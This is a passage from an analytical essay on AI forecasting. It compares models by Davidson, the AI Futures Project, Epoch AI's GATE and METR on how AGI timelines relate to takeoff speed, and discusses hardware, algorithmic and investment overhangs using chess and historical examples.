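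Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is harder to test with such results, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they wrote that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change what anyone thinks of their view. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still predicted change over decades. That prediction has not been disproved, mainly because too little time has passed to test it.

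They did make narrower predictions, including that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This weakens the prediction but doesn't refute it, because giving to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests.

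Narayanan and Kapoor's position on recursive self-improvement has changed more. In 2025 they thought AI researchers were "nowhere close" to it, but conceded that their own view was more likely to be wrong if it happened. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that people should take the possibility seriously, and that the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" something like it breaks the pattern. He still doesn't expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work.

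### Whether the last tasks would follow quickly

The strongest argument against a long, gradual takeoff is that AI able to do most research could soon learn to do the rest. Davidson used to worry more that the last 10% of tasks would hold back AI's impact. He now thinks AI capable of the other 90% would speed up research and attract so much investment that the remainder wouldn't take long. This argument also makes a very late AGI less likely. For AGI to arrive no earlier than 2060, developers would have to reach 2040 without building AI that could bring AGI within 20 years.

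Suppose that people working without AI would need 20 years to get from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks to AGI. Davidson expects AI to speed research up by only about 1.3 to 1.8 times at the start of this period, and at those rates the same work would take 11 to 15 years. If AI did 90% of the research instantly and the rest took as long as before, it would take only two. A takeoff could therefore be slow for most of the period and fast at the end, as AI took over more of the research.

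Erdil doubts that even the end would be fast. He thinks a researcher's job involves so much untidy detail that automating it won't be much easier than automating remote work in general. Experiments and data would also limit what extra researchers could achieve. If waiting for experiments took up a third of research time, for example, AI could never make research more than three times as fast, and 20 years of work would still take almost seven.

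He still gives about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress will be ten times faster for at least a few months while the world's computing power no more than doubles. He calls his arguments against this "not very strong", and if they fail, he thinks the chance is about even.

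## What models that forecast both quantities find

Davidson's 2023 model and the AI Futures Model of December 2025 simulate AI progress year by year to estimate both the date of AGI and the length of takeoff. In both models, earlier milestones tend to go with faster takeoffs. In Davidson's model, however, they tend to go with slower takeoffs when the difficulty of AGI is held fixed. These results depend on the modellers' assumptions, including some about which inputs go together.

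### How Davidson's model works

Davidson starts by estimating the training requirement, the computation needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. His median is 10³⁶ arithmetic operations. His best guess for the capability gap is a factor of 10,000, so AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks would need 10³². The model simulates how quickly the effective compute of the largest training run grows from 10³² to 10³⁶.

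Effective compute is the product of software efficiency, computation per dollar, and dollars spent. Davidson assumes that investors and governments "wake up" when AI can do about 6% of tasks. Developers then triple the largest training run's share of the world's chips every year until it reaches a cap, world spending on chips doubles about every three years, and research spending also rises. From historical data, he estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has produced about five doublings in computation per dollar, while each doubling of cumulative spending on software research has produced only about 1.25 doublings in efficiency.

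In a simplified calculation without automation, effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first and 2.5-fold once the share of chips stops rising, so crossing the gap takes around eight years. In the full model, more bottlenecks raise this to about 12 years, and automation then cuts it to about five. If AI does half of the research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. Running many copies of the AI raises output further, up to about eight times the original level.

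In the median results, most of the acceleration in software progress comes in the last two years before AI can automate all cognitive tasks. A decade before that point, software efficiency doubles every 2.9 years. The doubling time falls to 1.2 years with two years left and to about ten weeks with one year left.

Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, then repeated the exercise with a much lower training requirement:

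| Median training requirement | Median date of full automation | Median takeoff | Middle 80% of takeoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ operations | 2043 | 2.9 years | 0.8 to 12.5 years |
| 10³¹ operations | 2034 | 1.7 years | 0.5 to 6.1 years |

His own probabilities also allow for two things the model leaves out: sudden jumps in capability, and delays in developing and using AI. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he gives about a 25% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year if the median requirement is 10³⁶ operations, and about 40% if it is 10³¹. In the raw simulations, that chance is less than 20% for the higher requirement.

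### Why easier AGI means a faster takeoff

The easier AGI is to train, the smaller the maximum possible capability gap. If developers could train AGI with 1,000 times the effective compute of today's largest run, and today's AI can't yet do a fifth of cognitive tasks, then going from AI that can do a fifth of them to AGI must take less than a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute.

Developers would also cross the gap more quickly, because they could still increase the largest training run's share of the world's chips. In 2023, Davidson estimated that they could increase this share by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but that by 2030 only a factor of 10 to 100 would remain. He calculates that they could cross a hundredfold gap in two to three years even without help from automation.

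Some of the association comes from correlations that Davidson built into the simulations. He set them to draw smaller gaps and faster investment growth more often when AGI is easy. One reason is that if AGI requires an expensive kind of training that simpler tasks don't, the training requirement and the gap will both be large. But he suspects he made the correlations between assumptions too strong, which would exaggerate the extreme outcomes.

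The upper limit on the gap doesn't depend on those choices. Davidson also rejected simulations in which AI at the time could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research and development. This removed many simulations that combined an easy AGI with a wide gap, and lowered the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000. Early AGI and fast takeoff would therefore still be somewhat associated even if he had drawn the other assumptions independently.

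### How the correlation reverses

Davidson finds that, if the difficulty of full automation is held fixed, shortening takeoff by two years delays full automation by about three years. Takeoff is shorter because the gap is narrower, which also means that useful AI starts helping with research later.

The link between a smaller gap and a later AGI is easy to get backwards. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a review of Davidson's work, calls it counter-intuitive and recommends pointing it out wherever it arises. Davidson labels a narrow gap an "aggressive" setting because it makes takeoff faster, even though it also delays AGI.

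An invented example shows how both relationships can hold at once. Suppose AGI is either easy or hard, and the gap is either narrow or wide:

| AGI difficulty | Gap | Takeoff starts | AGI arrives | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Narrow | 2032 | 2033 | 1 year |
| Easy | Wide | 2027 | 2030 | 3 years |
| Hard | Narrow | 2044 | 2048 | 4 years |
| Hard | Wide | 2039 | 2045 | 6 years |

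Whether AGI is easy or hard, it arrives three years sooner in the case with the longer takeoff. But if all four cases are equally likely, later AGI goes with a longer takeoff, with a correlation of about 0.71. This is because the difference in difficulty moves the date by 15 years, far more than the three-year effect of the gap. Measuring dates from the start of takeoff lowers the correlation to about 0.55, so only part of the correlation comes from counting the length of takeoff in the arrival date.

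The sign of the overall correlation depends on how unsure the forecaster is about how hard AGI is. In this example, the correlation falls to zero if the forecaster is about 97% sure that AGI is easy, or about 97% sure that it is hard, and turns negative above that level of confidence. Two people could therefore agree on all eight dates and still disagree about whether short timelines make a fast takeoff more likely.

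The association may also fail for the latest arrivals of AGI, which might follow fairly short takeoffs. Davidson thinks AGI would probably arrive after 2060 only if the training requirement were very high and the gap narrow, because with a wide gap useful AI would arrive early enough to bring AGI forward. In the example, too, the 2048 arrival follows a shorter takeoff than the 2045 one.

### Newer data and doubts about the gap

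AI progress has been faster than Davidson expected. According to the AI Futures Project, his model predicted AGI in 2040 with his original settings, but gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on computing power and algorithms.

The same data should shorten estimates of takeoff. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026 and that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year. Effective compute would therefore grow 13-fold a year, compared with the fivefold growth that Davidson expected at the start of takeoff. If growth stayed at 13-fold, developers would cross a 10,000-fold gap in about 3.6 years instead of eight, even without further help from automation.

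The size of the gap is the weakest part of the model. Davidson's evidence ranges from comparisons of brain size, which suggest a gap of about 100, to the possibility that some tasks need a kind of training that uses far more compute, which suggests more than 100,000. His 10,000 is a compromise between them. The reviewer objects that several of these figures are lower bounds, so Davidson should give most weight to the largest instead of averaging them. Brain-size comparisons, for instance, treat intelligence as a single scale, but AI may be far better at some jobs than at others. A wider gap would slow takeoff and, if the difficulty of building AGI is held fixed, make AGI arrive earlier.

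The reviewer also doubts that better algorithms multiply computing power by the same factor at every scale. In one comparison, the advantage of transformers over an older design grew with the size of the training run. If that pattern continued from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ operations, Davidson's method would undervalue the switch to transformers by a factor of about 150. AGI would then need less physical computation than he thinks, and later software improvements would be worth more.

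Despite the objection about the gap, the reviewer thought there was a good chance that takeoff would be "much faster and sooner" than Davidson predicted, because a new technique like chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning, might take AI to AGI within a few years. Reasoning models have since made chain of thought central to AI. Progress on Epoch AI's capabilities index has been more than twice as fast with reasoning models, but they haven't produced a sudden jump to AGI. This is only one case, and the next technique might have a larger effect.

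### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model estimates difficulty from recent AI progress instead of from the brain. Its developers extend the trend in METR's time horizons until it reaches the horizon they think an automated coder needs, then convert that horizon into the effective compute required. They then simulate how soon a leading company would reach that level of effective compute, given its computing power, its staff and the help it gets from AI.

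After the automated coder, progress depends mostly on research taste, because extra coding soon achieves little without more chips. As AI's taste improves, research speeds up, but new ideas become harder to find. The developers compare these two effects by checking whether successive doublings of the research speed-up get faster or slower.

With the newer model's median settings, each doubling would take about 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 1.6 years at the *AI 2027* ratio and 13 years at the newer one. Growth in computing power would shorten the 13 years considerably.

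Across all simulations, 38% have doublings that get shorter, and 17% have speed-ups at least as aggressive as *AI 2027*'s. The second figure is about twice as high, at 35%, among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, although about two thirds of those still don't have such an aggressive speed-up. A superhuman coder is more capable than an automated coder, and matches a project whose human coders are all as good as the best one, work 30 times as fast and each have 30 copies.

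AI Futures Project gives two reasons for the association. Some assumptions make automation more powerful both before and after the superhuman coder, so the coder arrives sooner and later progress is faster. The developers also set up the simulations so that research taste tends to improve quickly when coding does. This is plausible, since both skills could benefit from the same training methods, but it is an input to the model rather than a result. The rise from 17% to 35% doesn't show how much each reason contributes.

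Computing power is a third link between timelines and takeoff speed. In a discussion of the model, one participant changed the expected growth of time horizons so that the automated coder arrived in January 2040, and superintelligence followed four years and two months later. Using a different setting to delay the automated coder to almost the same date gave the same takeoff length, compared with about 2.7 years under the default settings. The likely explanation is that the developers expect computing power to grow more slowly by 2040, so it would speed up a late takeoff less.

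### What the revisions did to dates and speed

The developers' revisions pushed the forecast dates later and slowed the forecast takeoff. With Eli Lifland's settings, the new model forecasts the superhuman coder about three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model did. In the five-year comparison, about two years of the delay come from assuming that AI speeds up research less before that milestone. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff adds a year, and so does accounting for the computing power that experiments need. Takeoff in 38% of the new model's simulations is still at least as fast as the old median. A correction in January 2026 moved the superhuman coder slightly later and made takeoff a little slower.

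The forecasters adjust the model's results in ways that break the pattern. Lifland moves the median date for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because he suspects unknown mistakes in the model and thinks a lack of training data could slow progress. Yet he raises the chance that superintelligence follows within three years from 43% to 60%. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, all of which could accelerate takeoff. It also doesn't account for researchers with abundant AI labour moving to projects that need less computing power.

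Kokotajlo likewise moves the date of the automated coder a year later, to 2030, and shifts some probability towards faster takeoffs. He isn't sure that shorter timelines mean faster takeoff. He partly expects a late takeoff to be extremely fast, because chips will have piled up by then and the first methods to succeed will use them inefficiently. This is compatible with the simulated link between late dates and slow growth in computing power, because the stock of chips could be huge in 2040 even if it is growing slowly. The effect on takeoff depends on how much of that stock developers can quickly put to better use.

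Events in 2026 provide more evidence about timelines than about takeoff speed. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 would be evidence for shorter timelines. Todd put growth in early 2026 at an annualised rate of eightfold. Kokotajlo didn't expect much comparable evidence about takeoff within a year, and thought disputes about how to model it mattered more. A forecaster who now expects the automated coder sooner because of the revenue figures should therefore be cautious about also forecasting a faster takeoff because the model correlates the two.

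### GATE and METR's simpler model

GATE, a model from Epoch AI, is closer to Davidson's than to the AI Futures Model. Like Davidson's, it uses the human brain to estimate how much computation AGI needs, and simulates AI taking over a growing share of research tasks. With its median settings, AGI arrives in 2034. Unlike the AI Futures Model, GATE includes how AI's effects on the wider economy feed back into AI progress. This feedback matters most in a long takeoff, when companies have time to spend the proceeds of automation on new chip factories.

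GATE and Davidson's model both continue past the full automation of AI research, but AI Futures Project notes that the developers of neither model claim to model that period well. The models are therefore better evidence about progress toward AGI than about progress from AGI to superintelligence. Their agreement on other points is also weaker evidence because they share a method for estimating difficulty.

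METR's model is a deliberate simplification of the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. METR objects that the larger model depends too heavily on whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. Changing that one assumption can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler version leaves out time horizons and research taste, and uses these equations:

S′ = R·S^(1−β)

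R = (L/(1−f))^α·C^ζ

S is software efficiency, S′ is its rate of increase, and R is research output. L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The first equation has the same form as the one for the research feedback loop. In the second, people do only the tasks that AI can't, so automating half of the tasks doubles the labour available for each remaining one. The share f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows and approaches 100% without reaching it.

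The exponent α is small, because extra labour without extra experiments doesn't help much. If α is 0.2, automating 99% of tasks multiplies effective labour by 100 but research output by only 2.5. The median simulation still reaches 99% automation in 2032, and by 2035 research output in most simulations is 300 to 3,000 times its original level. Growth in computing power accounts for much of the increase that doesn't come from automation.

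METR presents these results as forecasts of dates only. The forecasts end before superintelligence, and because the model has no separate measure of research taste, it can't show how much faster research might become once AI chooses experiments better than people do. But the model covers part of what Davidson calls takeoff, and in that part later dates go with slower progress. METR assumes that AI could do 25% to 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, and is unsure how much more effective compute the rest would need. Going from 50% to 99% takes about 1,000 times as much effective compute at one end of METR's range and 240 million times as much at the other. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, that takes 2.7 years or 7.5 years. Every simulation starts from roughly the same level today, so those with slower progress also reach 99% later.

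METR built the model in about 15 hours, and its parameters are educated guesses. Its agreement with the AI Futures Model shows that the forecast date doesn't depend on every detail of the larger model. But the two models share most of their structure, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

### Which assumptions drive the correlation

Davidson found that the training requirement affects takeoff speed more than any other assumption, followed by the capability gap, the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel, and the returns to software research. The table shows how these and other shared assumptions affect the date of AGI and the speed of takeoff when everything else stays the same. Takeoff here means the period from when AI can do a fifth of cognitive tasks to when it can do all of them, except in the last two rows, where it means the period from AGI to superintelligence.

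| Change in assumption | AGI date | Takeoff | Association it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is easier | Earlier | Faster | Early with fast |
| Gap is narrower, at the same AGI difficulty | Later | Faster | Late with fast |
| Research gives better returns | Earlier | Faster | Early with fast |
| Computing power grows faster | Earlier | Faster | Early with fast |
| AGI costs more to run, with the same training | Same, though full automation may come later | Slower at first | Late with slow, or none |
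| AGI uses more thinking time to make up for less training | Earlier | Slower at first | Early with slow |

The models represent these assumptions differently. The AI Futures Model represents difficulty as the time horizon an automated coder needs, and its nearest equivalent to the gap is how far an automated coder's research taste falls short of the best human's. But in either model, better returns to research or faster growth in computing power should make the dates earlier and takeoff faster.

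Early timelines correlate with fast takeoff overall because most of the rows that link early with fast or late with slow concern things forecasters are very unsure about. The correlation would weaken if forecasters learned how difficult AGI is but remained unsure about the gap.

### When early AGI is expensive to run

Training an AI system usually takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Under Davidson's best guesses, a developer able to train AGI could run about 10 trillion copies, so the computation needed to run AI rarely limits automation in his model. It could matter more if AGI turned out to be easy to train, because the developer would then have fewer chips when AGI arrived.

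The next table scales down Davidson's figure of 10 trillion copies in proportion to the training requirement. The last column shows the result if each copy needs 100 times as much compute to run as he expects.

| Training requirement | Copies at the expected cost | Copies at 100 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ operations | 10 trillion | 100 billion |
| 10³¹ operations | 100 million | 1 million |
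| 10²⁸ operations | 100,000 | 1,000 |

In the first row, the extra computation hardly matters, because even 100 billion copies would far outnumber human researchers. In the last row, it leaves the developer with 1,000 copies, fewer than the tens of thousands of people Davidson counts as working on software for leading AI systems. AGI would arrive early but add little to research at first. Davidson similarly warns that a requirement below 10²⁸ operations might leave too little computing power to run enough AGIs to accelerate research much.

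High running costs go with earlier AGI only if developers accept them in exchange for less training. If each copy needs more chips but training is just as hard, AGI arrives no sooner, and replacing all human cognitive work may take longer. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which choosing among 100 solutions to maths problems helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He thinks such trade-offs could reduce the training needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Including them in his model shortens its best-guess timeline by about five years.

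The slow start might not last long. METR assumes that better software cuts the cost of running AI as quickly as the cost of training it. If efficiency improves fivefold a year, a hundredfold cost disadvantage disappears in just under three years, or sooner if the expensive copies help with the research. Davidson expects superintelligence within a year of AGI even if running costs or experiments slow progress.

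Takeoff speed also depends on the endpoints used to measure it. Extra thinking time could shorten the period between AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them, because developers could close the last part of the gap without more training. Reaching AGI early in this way would mean a faster takeoff by Davidson's measure, which covers that period, but a slower one if measured from AGI to superintelligence.

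## Overhang, the unused resources that could speed up later progress

Takeoff speed depends partly on how many resources developers have left unused when takeoff begins. This overhang could make AI improve faster until it is used up.

### Two meanings of the term

Nick Bostrom popularized the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, though Sandberg had used "hardware overhang" four years earlier in *Why early singularities are softer*. Yudkowsky described the idea even earlier, in *hard takeoff*, where he argued that computers had become so fast relative to AI theory that getting AI right could cause a huge, abrupt jolt.

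Bostrom wanted to know how long human-level AI would take to become superintelligent. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, gives his equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. An overhang temporarily lowers recalcitrance. For example, a project could buy many more chips once its AI works, or let an AI that reads quickly learn from the whole internet.

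AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines hardware overhang as having enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time someone develops the software. If the software comes before the hardware is cheap, the first powerful AI is expensive and rare.

People who debate AI policy often use "overhang" to mean how far leading developers could quickly increase their training compute if they wanted to and the rules let them, which is how AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* measures it. This kind of overhang can exist long before AGI.

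The post *Taboo “compute overhang”* recommends defining the term at every use or avoiding it. When asked what "hardware overhang" meant, the author's friends most often said that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author doesn't find this definition useful, because sufficiently good algorithms would need very little hardware.

One comment on the post distinguishes two kinds of overhang. The overhang before AGI is the chips that developers could quickly add to their largest training runs. The overhang after AGI is the extra intelligence developers could get from the same chips with better algorithms. A company that already trains on every chip it can get has no overhang before AGI, but its first AGI might still use algorithms a thousand times less efficient than the best possible ones.

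Shorter timelines don't necessarily mean less overhang after AGI, contrary to the commenter's view. An early AGI has fewer chips to draw on, but researchers have also had less time to improve its algorithms, so more improvements remain to be found.

### What can build up

| Stock | What fills it | What drains it | How quickly developers could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Factories make more and cheaper chips than AI developers use | Larger training runs, more experiments, more copies of AI at work | Weeks or months for chips already in data centres |
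| Investment | Investors and governments can afford more than they spend | Spending on chips, staff and data centres | Months to commit the money, often years to build with it |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Faster chips and larger models make new methods possible | Researchers find better methods and developers adopt them | Weeks or months for known methods, unpredictable for unknown ones |
| Data | People, companies and AI systems produce records that nobody has trained on | Training on those records | By the next training run, if developers can get access |

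Chips used for training can run many copies of the finished system. devrandom (2024) estimates in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* that the hardware used to train an AGI based on language models could run a million or more copies of it.

A common rule of thumb gives a similar figure. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token, or fragment of text, in its training data. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for every token it produces. If training uses D tokens and lasts T seconds, and each copy produces v tokens a second, the training hardware can run this many copies:

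copies = 3D / (T·v)

With 30 trillion tokens, 100 days of training and 10 tokens a second per copy, the training chips could run about a million copies. The true number would be lower if the chips worked less efficiently when running the model than when training it. Copies that reason at length would also get less done. But the number tends to rise as models grow. A comment on *Cruxes for overhang* notes that a model three times larger takes nine times as much compute to train, but only three times as much to run.

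Investors can change their minds quickly, but a rush of money may not speed up progress much. In renewable energy, funding in developed countries rose steeply around 1980 after an oil crisis, but *Superintelligence 6* found surprisingly little relationship between funding and several measures of progress. This was only a brief look at one field, but it is a reason not to assume that unspent money would speed up progress if it were spent.

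In 2014, one member of the reading group noticed another problem with Bostrom's examples. An AI that could read quickly would probably have read most of the internet before reaching human level, so that content would no longer be an unused resource. This has largely proved true of large language models, because developers trained them on much of the public web long before AGI. The remaining overhang in data is mostly private data and whatever AI systems learn in use.

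*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* makes a similar objection about hardware. Researchers with a promising AI would already be running it on nearly as much hardware as they could get, so they would have little left to add. Another member of the reading group suggested that hardware could remain unused if earlier systems couldn't use it at all, perhaps because the right algorithm fails completely until it is finished. But the sudden improvement in the algorithm would then need its own explanation, as this reader pointed out, because spare hardware could make the jump larger but wouldn't cause it.

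### How a frozen limit creates a jump

Suppose a government caps training runs at the amount of computation that $1 billion buys today. Chips keep getting cheaper, so a dollar buys 40% more computation each year. Before the cap, developers were also doubling their budgets every year, so their largest runs grew 2.8-fold a year.

| Years after the freeze | Cost of the largest permitted run | Run that $1 billion could buy | Run that a budget doubling every year could buy |
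|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $714 million | 1.4 times the limit | 2.8 times the limit |
| 3 | $364 million | 2.7 times the limit | 22 times the limit |
| 5 | $186 million | 5.4 times the limit | 172 times the limit |

If computation per dollar grows by a factor c each year and budgets by a factor b, the overhang after t years is (b·c)ᵗ. When the government lifts the limit after five years, a developer whose budget is still $1 billion can immediately train with 5.4 times as much computation. At the old rate, that increase would have taken about 1.6 years. Cheaper chips alone therefore recover about a third of the lost time. Developers could recover all five years only if their budgets had kept growing during the freeze and enough chips were available.

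Better algorithms add less to the jump, because developers can use them without exceeding the limit. The exceptions are methods that work well only in larger training runs.

A jump in computation also doesn't guarantee an equal jump in capability. Once a freeze ends, developers might catch up completely with where they would have been, or they might just resume progress at the old rate. In *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts expects something in between, because developers learn from each increase in scale. A run of 10²⁸ operations would probably go better if they had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. They could also lose revenue, talented staff and user data during a freeze, all of which would have helped later progress. There would be no sudden jump if the government raised the limit gradually or never lifted it.

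### Catch-up growth in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for this pattern in history and found no good examples. It examined several hundred graphs from 21 case studies in the group's investigation of discontinuous progress and 135 entries in a database of technologies' costs and production. A clear example would show a steady trend, a pause caused by something external, such as war or regulation, and then rapid growth back to the trend because an important input had kept improving.

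The land speed record came closest to an overhang. Progress stopped in 1939 and didn't properly resume until 1963. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the Second World War, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds then rose extremely quickly for two years. They never quite returned to the old trend, and another pause followed. Record-breaking cars cost at most tens of millions of dollars, and few people were trying to build them. If the record had mattered more, someone might have built a jet car sooner and made progress more even.

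Progress in optical fibre paused and then returned fully to trend, which looks more like an overhang on a graph. But the pause happened because the next generation of cables needed three changes to work together, so it resembles a delay caused by a missing insight more than one caused by a ban.

The researcher also considered alcohol, which the United States banned from 1920 to 1933 while industrial methods improved. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which gives no sign of a sudden fall in production costs. This is a weak test because the researcher couldn't find figures for the costs themselves. In the discussion *are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, one participant thought the US navy between the world wars might have followed a similar pattern, but the other great powers' navies didn't, and a navy's size depends more on international tensions than on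 technology.

The search is good evidence that rapid catch-up isn't automatic, but it can't give a reliable estimate of how often catch-up happens, because the post doesn't include a count of the technologies that had a suitable pause. If only a handful did, the hundreds of graphs are much less informative, because the rest couldn't have shown an overhang.

AI may also be more likely than these technologies to catch up after a pause. One reader of the post argued that overhangs are rare because progress usually depends on research into the technology itself, whereas AI may depend on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. But AI companies are among the biggest buyers of advanced chips, so AI Impacts expects a pause to slow progress in chips too, which would make catch-up less likely. A pause in building racing cars didn't slow progress in jet engines, because the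 cars' builders bought almost none of them.

### Modern chess programs on old computers

Chess gives a more direct measure of how much better algorithms can do with the same hardware. *Measuring hardware overhang* describes a 2020 experiment with Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs. The experimenter simulated older computers by limiting how many positions the program could examine. Stockfish played 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and a series of older programs, and the experimenter then matched each speed to the computers of a particular year.

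IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. An early experiment estimated that Stockfish 8 could have played at Kasparov's level on a desktop computer from 1994. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* revised that date to 1997 in 2021, using speeds measured on real machines. Programs of the time reached that level on ordinary computers only in about 2006. By this estimate, desktop computers were fast enough to match Kasparov for roughly nine years before anyone wrote a program good enough to do it.

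The advantage shrinks on very slow hardware. The revision measured strength in Elo points, a scale where a player rated 200 points higher than an opponent can expect to score about 76%.

| Positions examined per move | Stockfish 8's Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 34,000 | 2716 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

Reducing computation 128-fold from the top of this range lowers the score by 325 points, and reducing it another 32-fold lowers the score by more than 1,000 additional points. A better algorithm can therefore replace a great deal of hardware, but not once computation falls too low.

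*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reverses the test. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, from 2021, but good desktop processors became only about eight times faster in those years. Based on very short games, the experimenter attributes 30–50% of the improvement in play to hardware and the rest to algorithms.

Such gains also occur outside chess. The wiki entry *computing overhang* cites a standard production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

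Still, nobody could have used the chess overhang of 1997 quickly. Programmers took years to find the improvements. They also tested changes to Stockfish by playing thousands of fast games, which would have taken far longer on 1997 computers, so some improvements couldn't be found until the hardware got better. An AI that could do the research itself might find such improvements sooner, but the experiments don't measure how much sooner.

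The chess results also count only the computation needed to run a program, not to train one. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network as today's AI systems do, adapts less well to old computers and needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 points. Old machines may also have too little memory to run a large network. AI's algorithmic overhang could be larger or smaller than the hundredfold to thousandfold gain in chess.

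### How much remained in 2026

Davidson estimates how much developers could still increase the largest training run's share of the world's chips, which gives a rough upper limit on the hardware overhang. If the room for increase shrinks at a steady rate between his figures for 2023 and 2030, developers could still increase that share by a factor of very roughly 100 to 1,000 in 2026. METR's assumptions imply that effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that rate, making the whole increase at once would equal about 1.8 to 2.7 years of progress.

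Developers couldn't get most of those chips at short notice. Many are unsuitable for training or scattered among different owners, and the suitable ones are rarely idle. A company could divert chips from its customers and researchers, but it would lose revenue and slow its own experiments. If the diverted chips tripled the size of its largest training run, the company would gain about five months of progress at METR's rate.

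The investment overhang is probably larger in dollars. Based on Erdil's estimate of what people earn from remote work, AI that could do all of it would justify enormous spending. But the leading developers already spend so much on computing power that, by Epoch AI's estimates, expanding further means waiting a year or more for a new data centre, and eventually for new chip factories. Until then, extra money mostly raises the price of existing chips or moves them from one company to another.

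Electricity can hold back growth even when chips are available. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that power, cooling, networking and data centres all expand at the pace of construction, and could limit AI before AGI arrives. Its model lets developers deploy a system only if

C_req ≤ C_phys

C_req is the computing power the system needs, and C_phys is what the infrastructure can support. The model compares different amounts of physical headroom when software alone would reach AGI. With a headroom of 8, infrastructure stays ahead of software. At 0.75, it falls short before AGI, which is the opposite of a hardware overhang. These values are assumptions, and the model can't be used to determine which is closest to the real world, but local opposition to data centres makes the lower values more plausible.

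Developers who use chips and power as fast as suppliers can provide them leave few unused resources to speed up later progress. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers encouraging this by having large, well-funded teams keep buying the most advanced hardware. One of those teams would then probably build the first superintelligence before hardware became cheap enough for smaller groups to do so. The paper warns that this could also speed up AI and leave less time for safety research, so it might increase existential risk overall.

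Buying chips does much less to reduce the algorithmic overhang. Even with every chip in use, automated researchers might find ways to get far more from each one. The software feedback loop would depend on these possible gains, and nobody has a reliable estimate of their size.

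## Whether short timelines with slow takeoff are the safest combination

In OpenAI's February 2023 statement "Planning for AGI and beyond", its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many people at the company considered short timelines with slow takeoff the "safest quadrant" of the four combinations. *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a forum post about the statement, quotes his reasons. If AGI came soon, developers might find it easier to coordinate, and takeoff would probably be slower because the compute overhang would be smaller. A slower takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

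Altman measured takeoff from the first AGI to its more powerful successors. In the same statement, OpenAI said it wanted to release weaker systems along the way so people could learn from them while the stakes were low. It also expected the final stages to go quickly even if the transition started slowly. The company therefore hoped for a slow takeoff more than it predicted one.

### The case in four premises

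*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a 2023 post by Hadshar and Lintz, expands Altman's brief remarks into a full argument:

1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one.
2. It is more likely if AGI comes soon.
3. Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, so people should be willing to give up some of the second to get more of the first.
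4. People can get through such a takeoff safely.

Neither author worked at OpenAI, and neither fully accepted the conclusion. They wanted to state the company's position as strongly as they could so that critics could engage with it. They conceded that long timelines with an equally slow takeoff would be better, because people would have just as much time during takeoff and more time before it. The argument for short timelines therefore depends on the second premise, that an early AGI makes a slow takeoff more likely. If that premise is false, there is no reason to give up the extra years.

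### Whether a slow takeoff is safer

Hadshar and Lintz want safety work and regulation to keep pace with what AI can do. In a fast takeoff, people have little time to respond to new abilities, or to agree on limits once the danger is obvious. In a discontinuous one, AI can suddenly become too capable for existing safeguards. A continuous takeoff also helps researchers who plan to use each generation of AI to make the next one safe, because successive generations are closer in ability.

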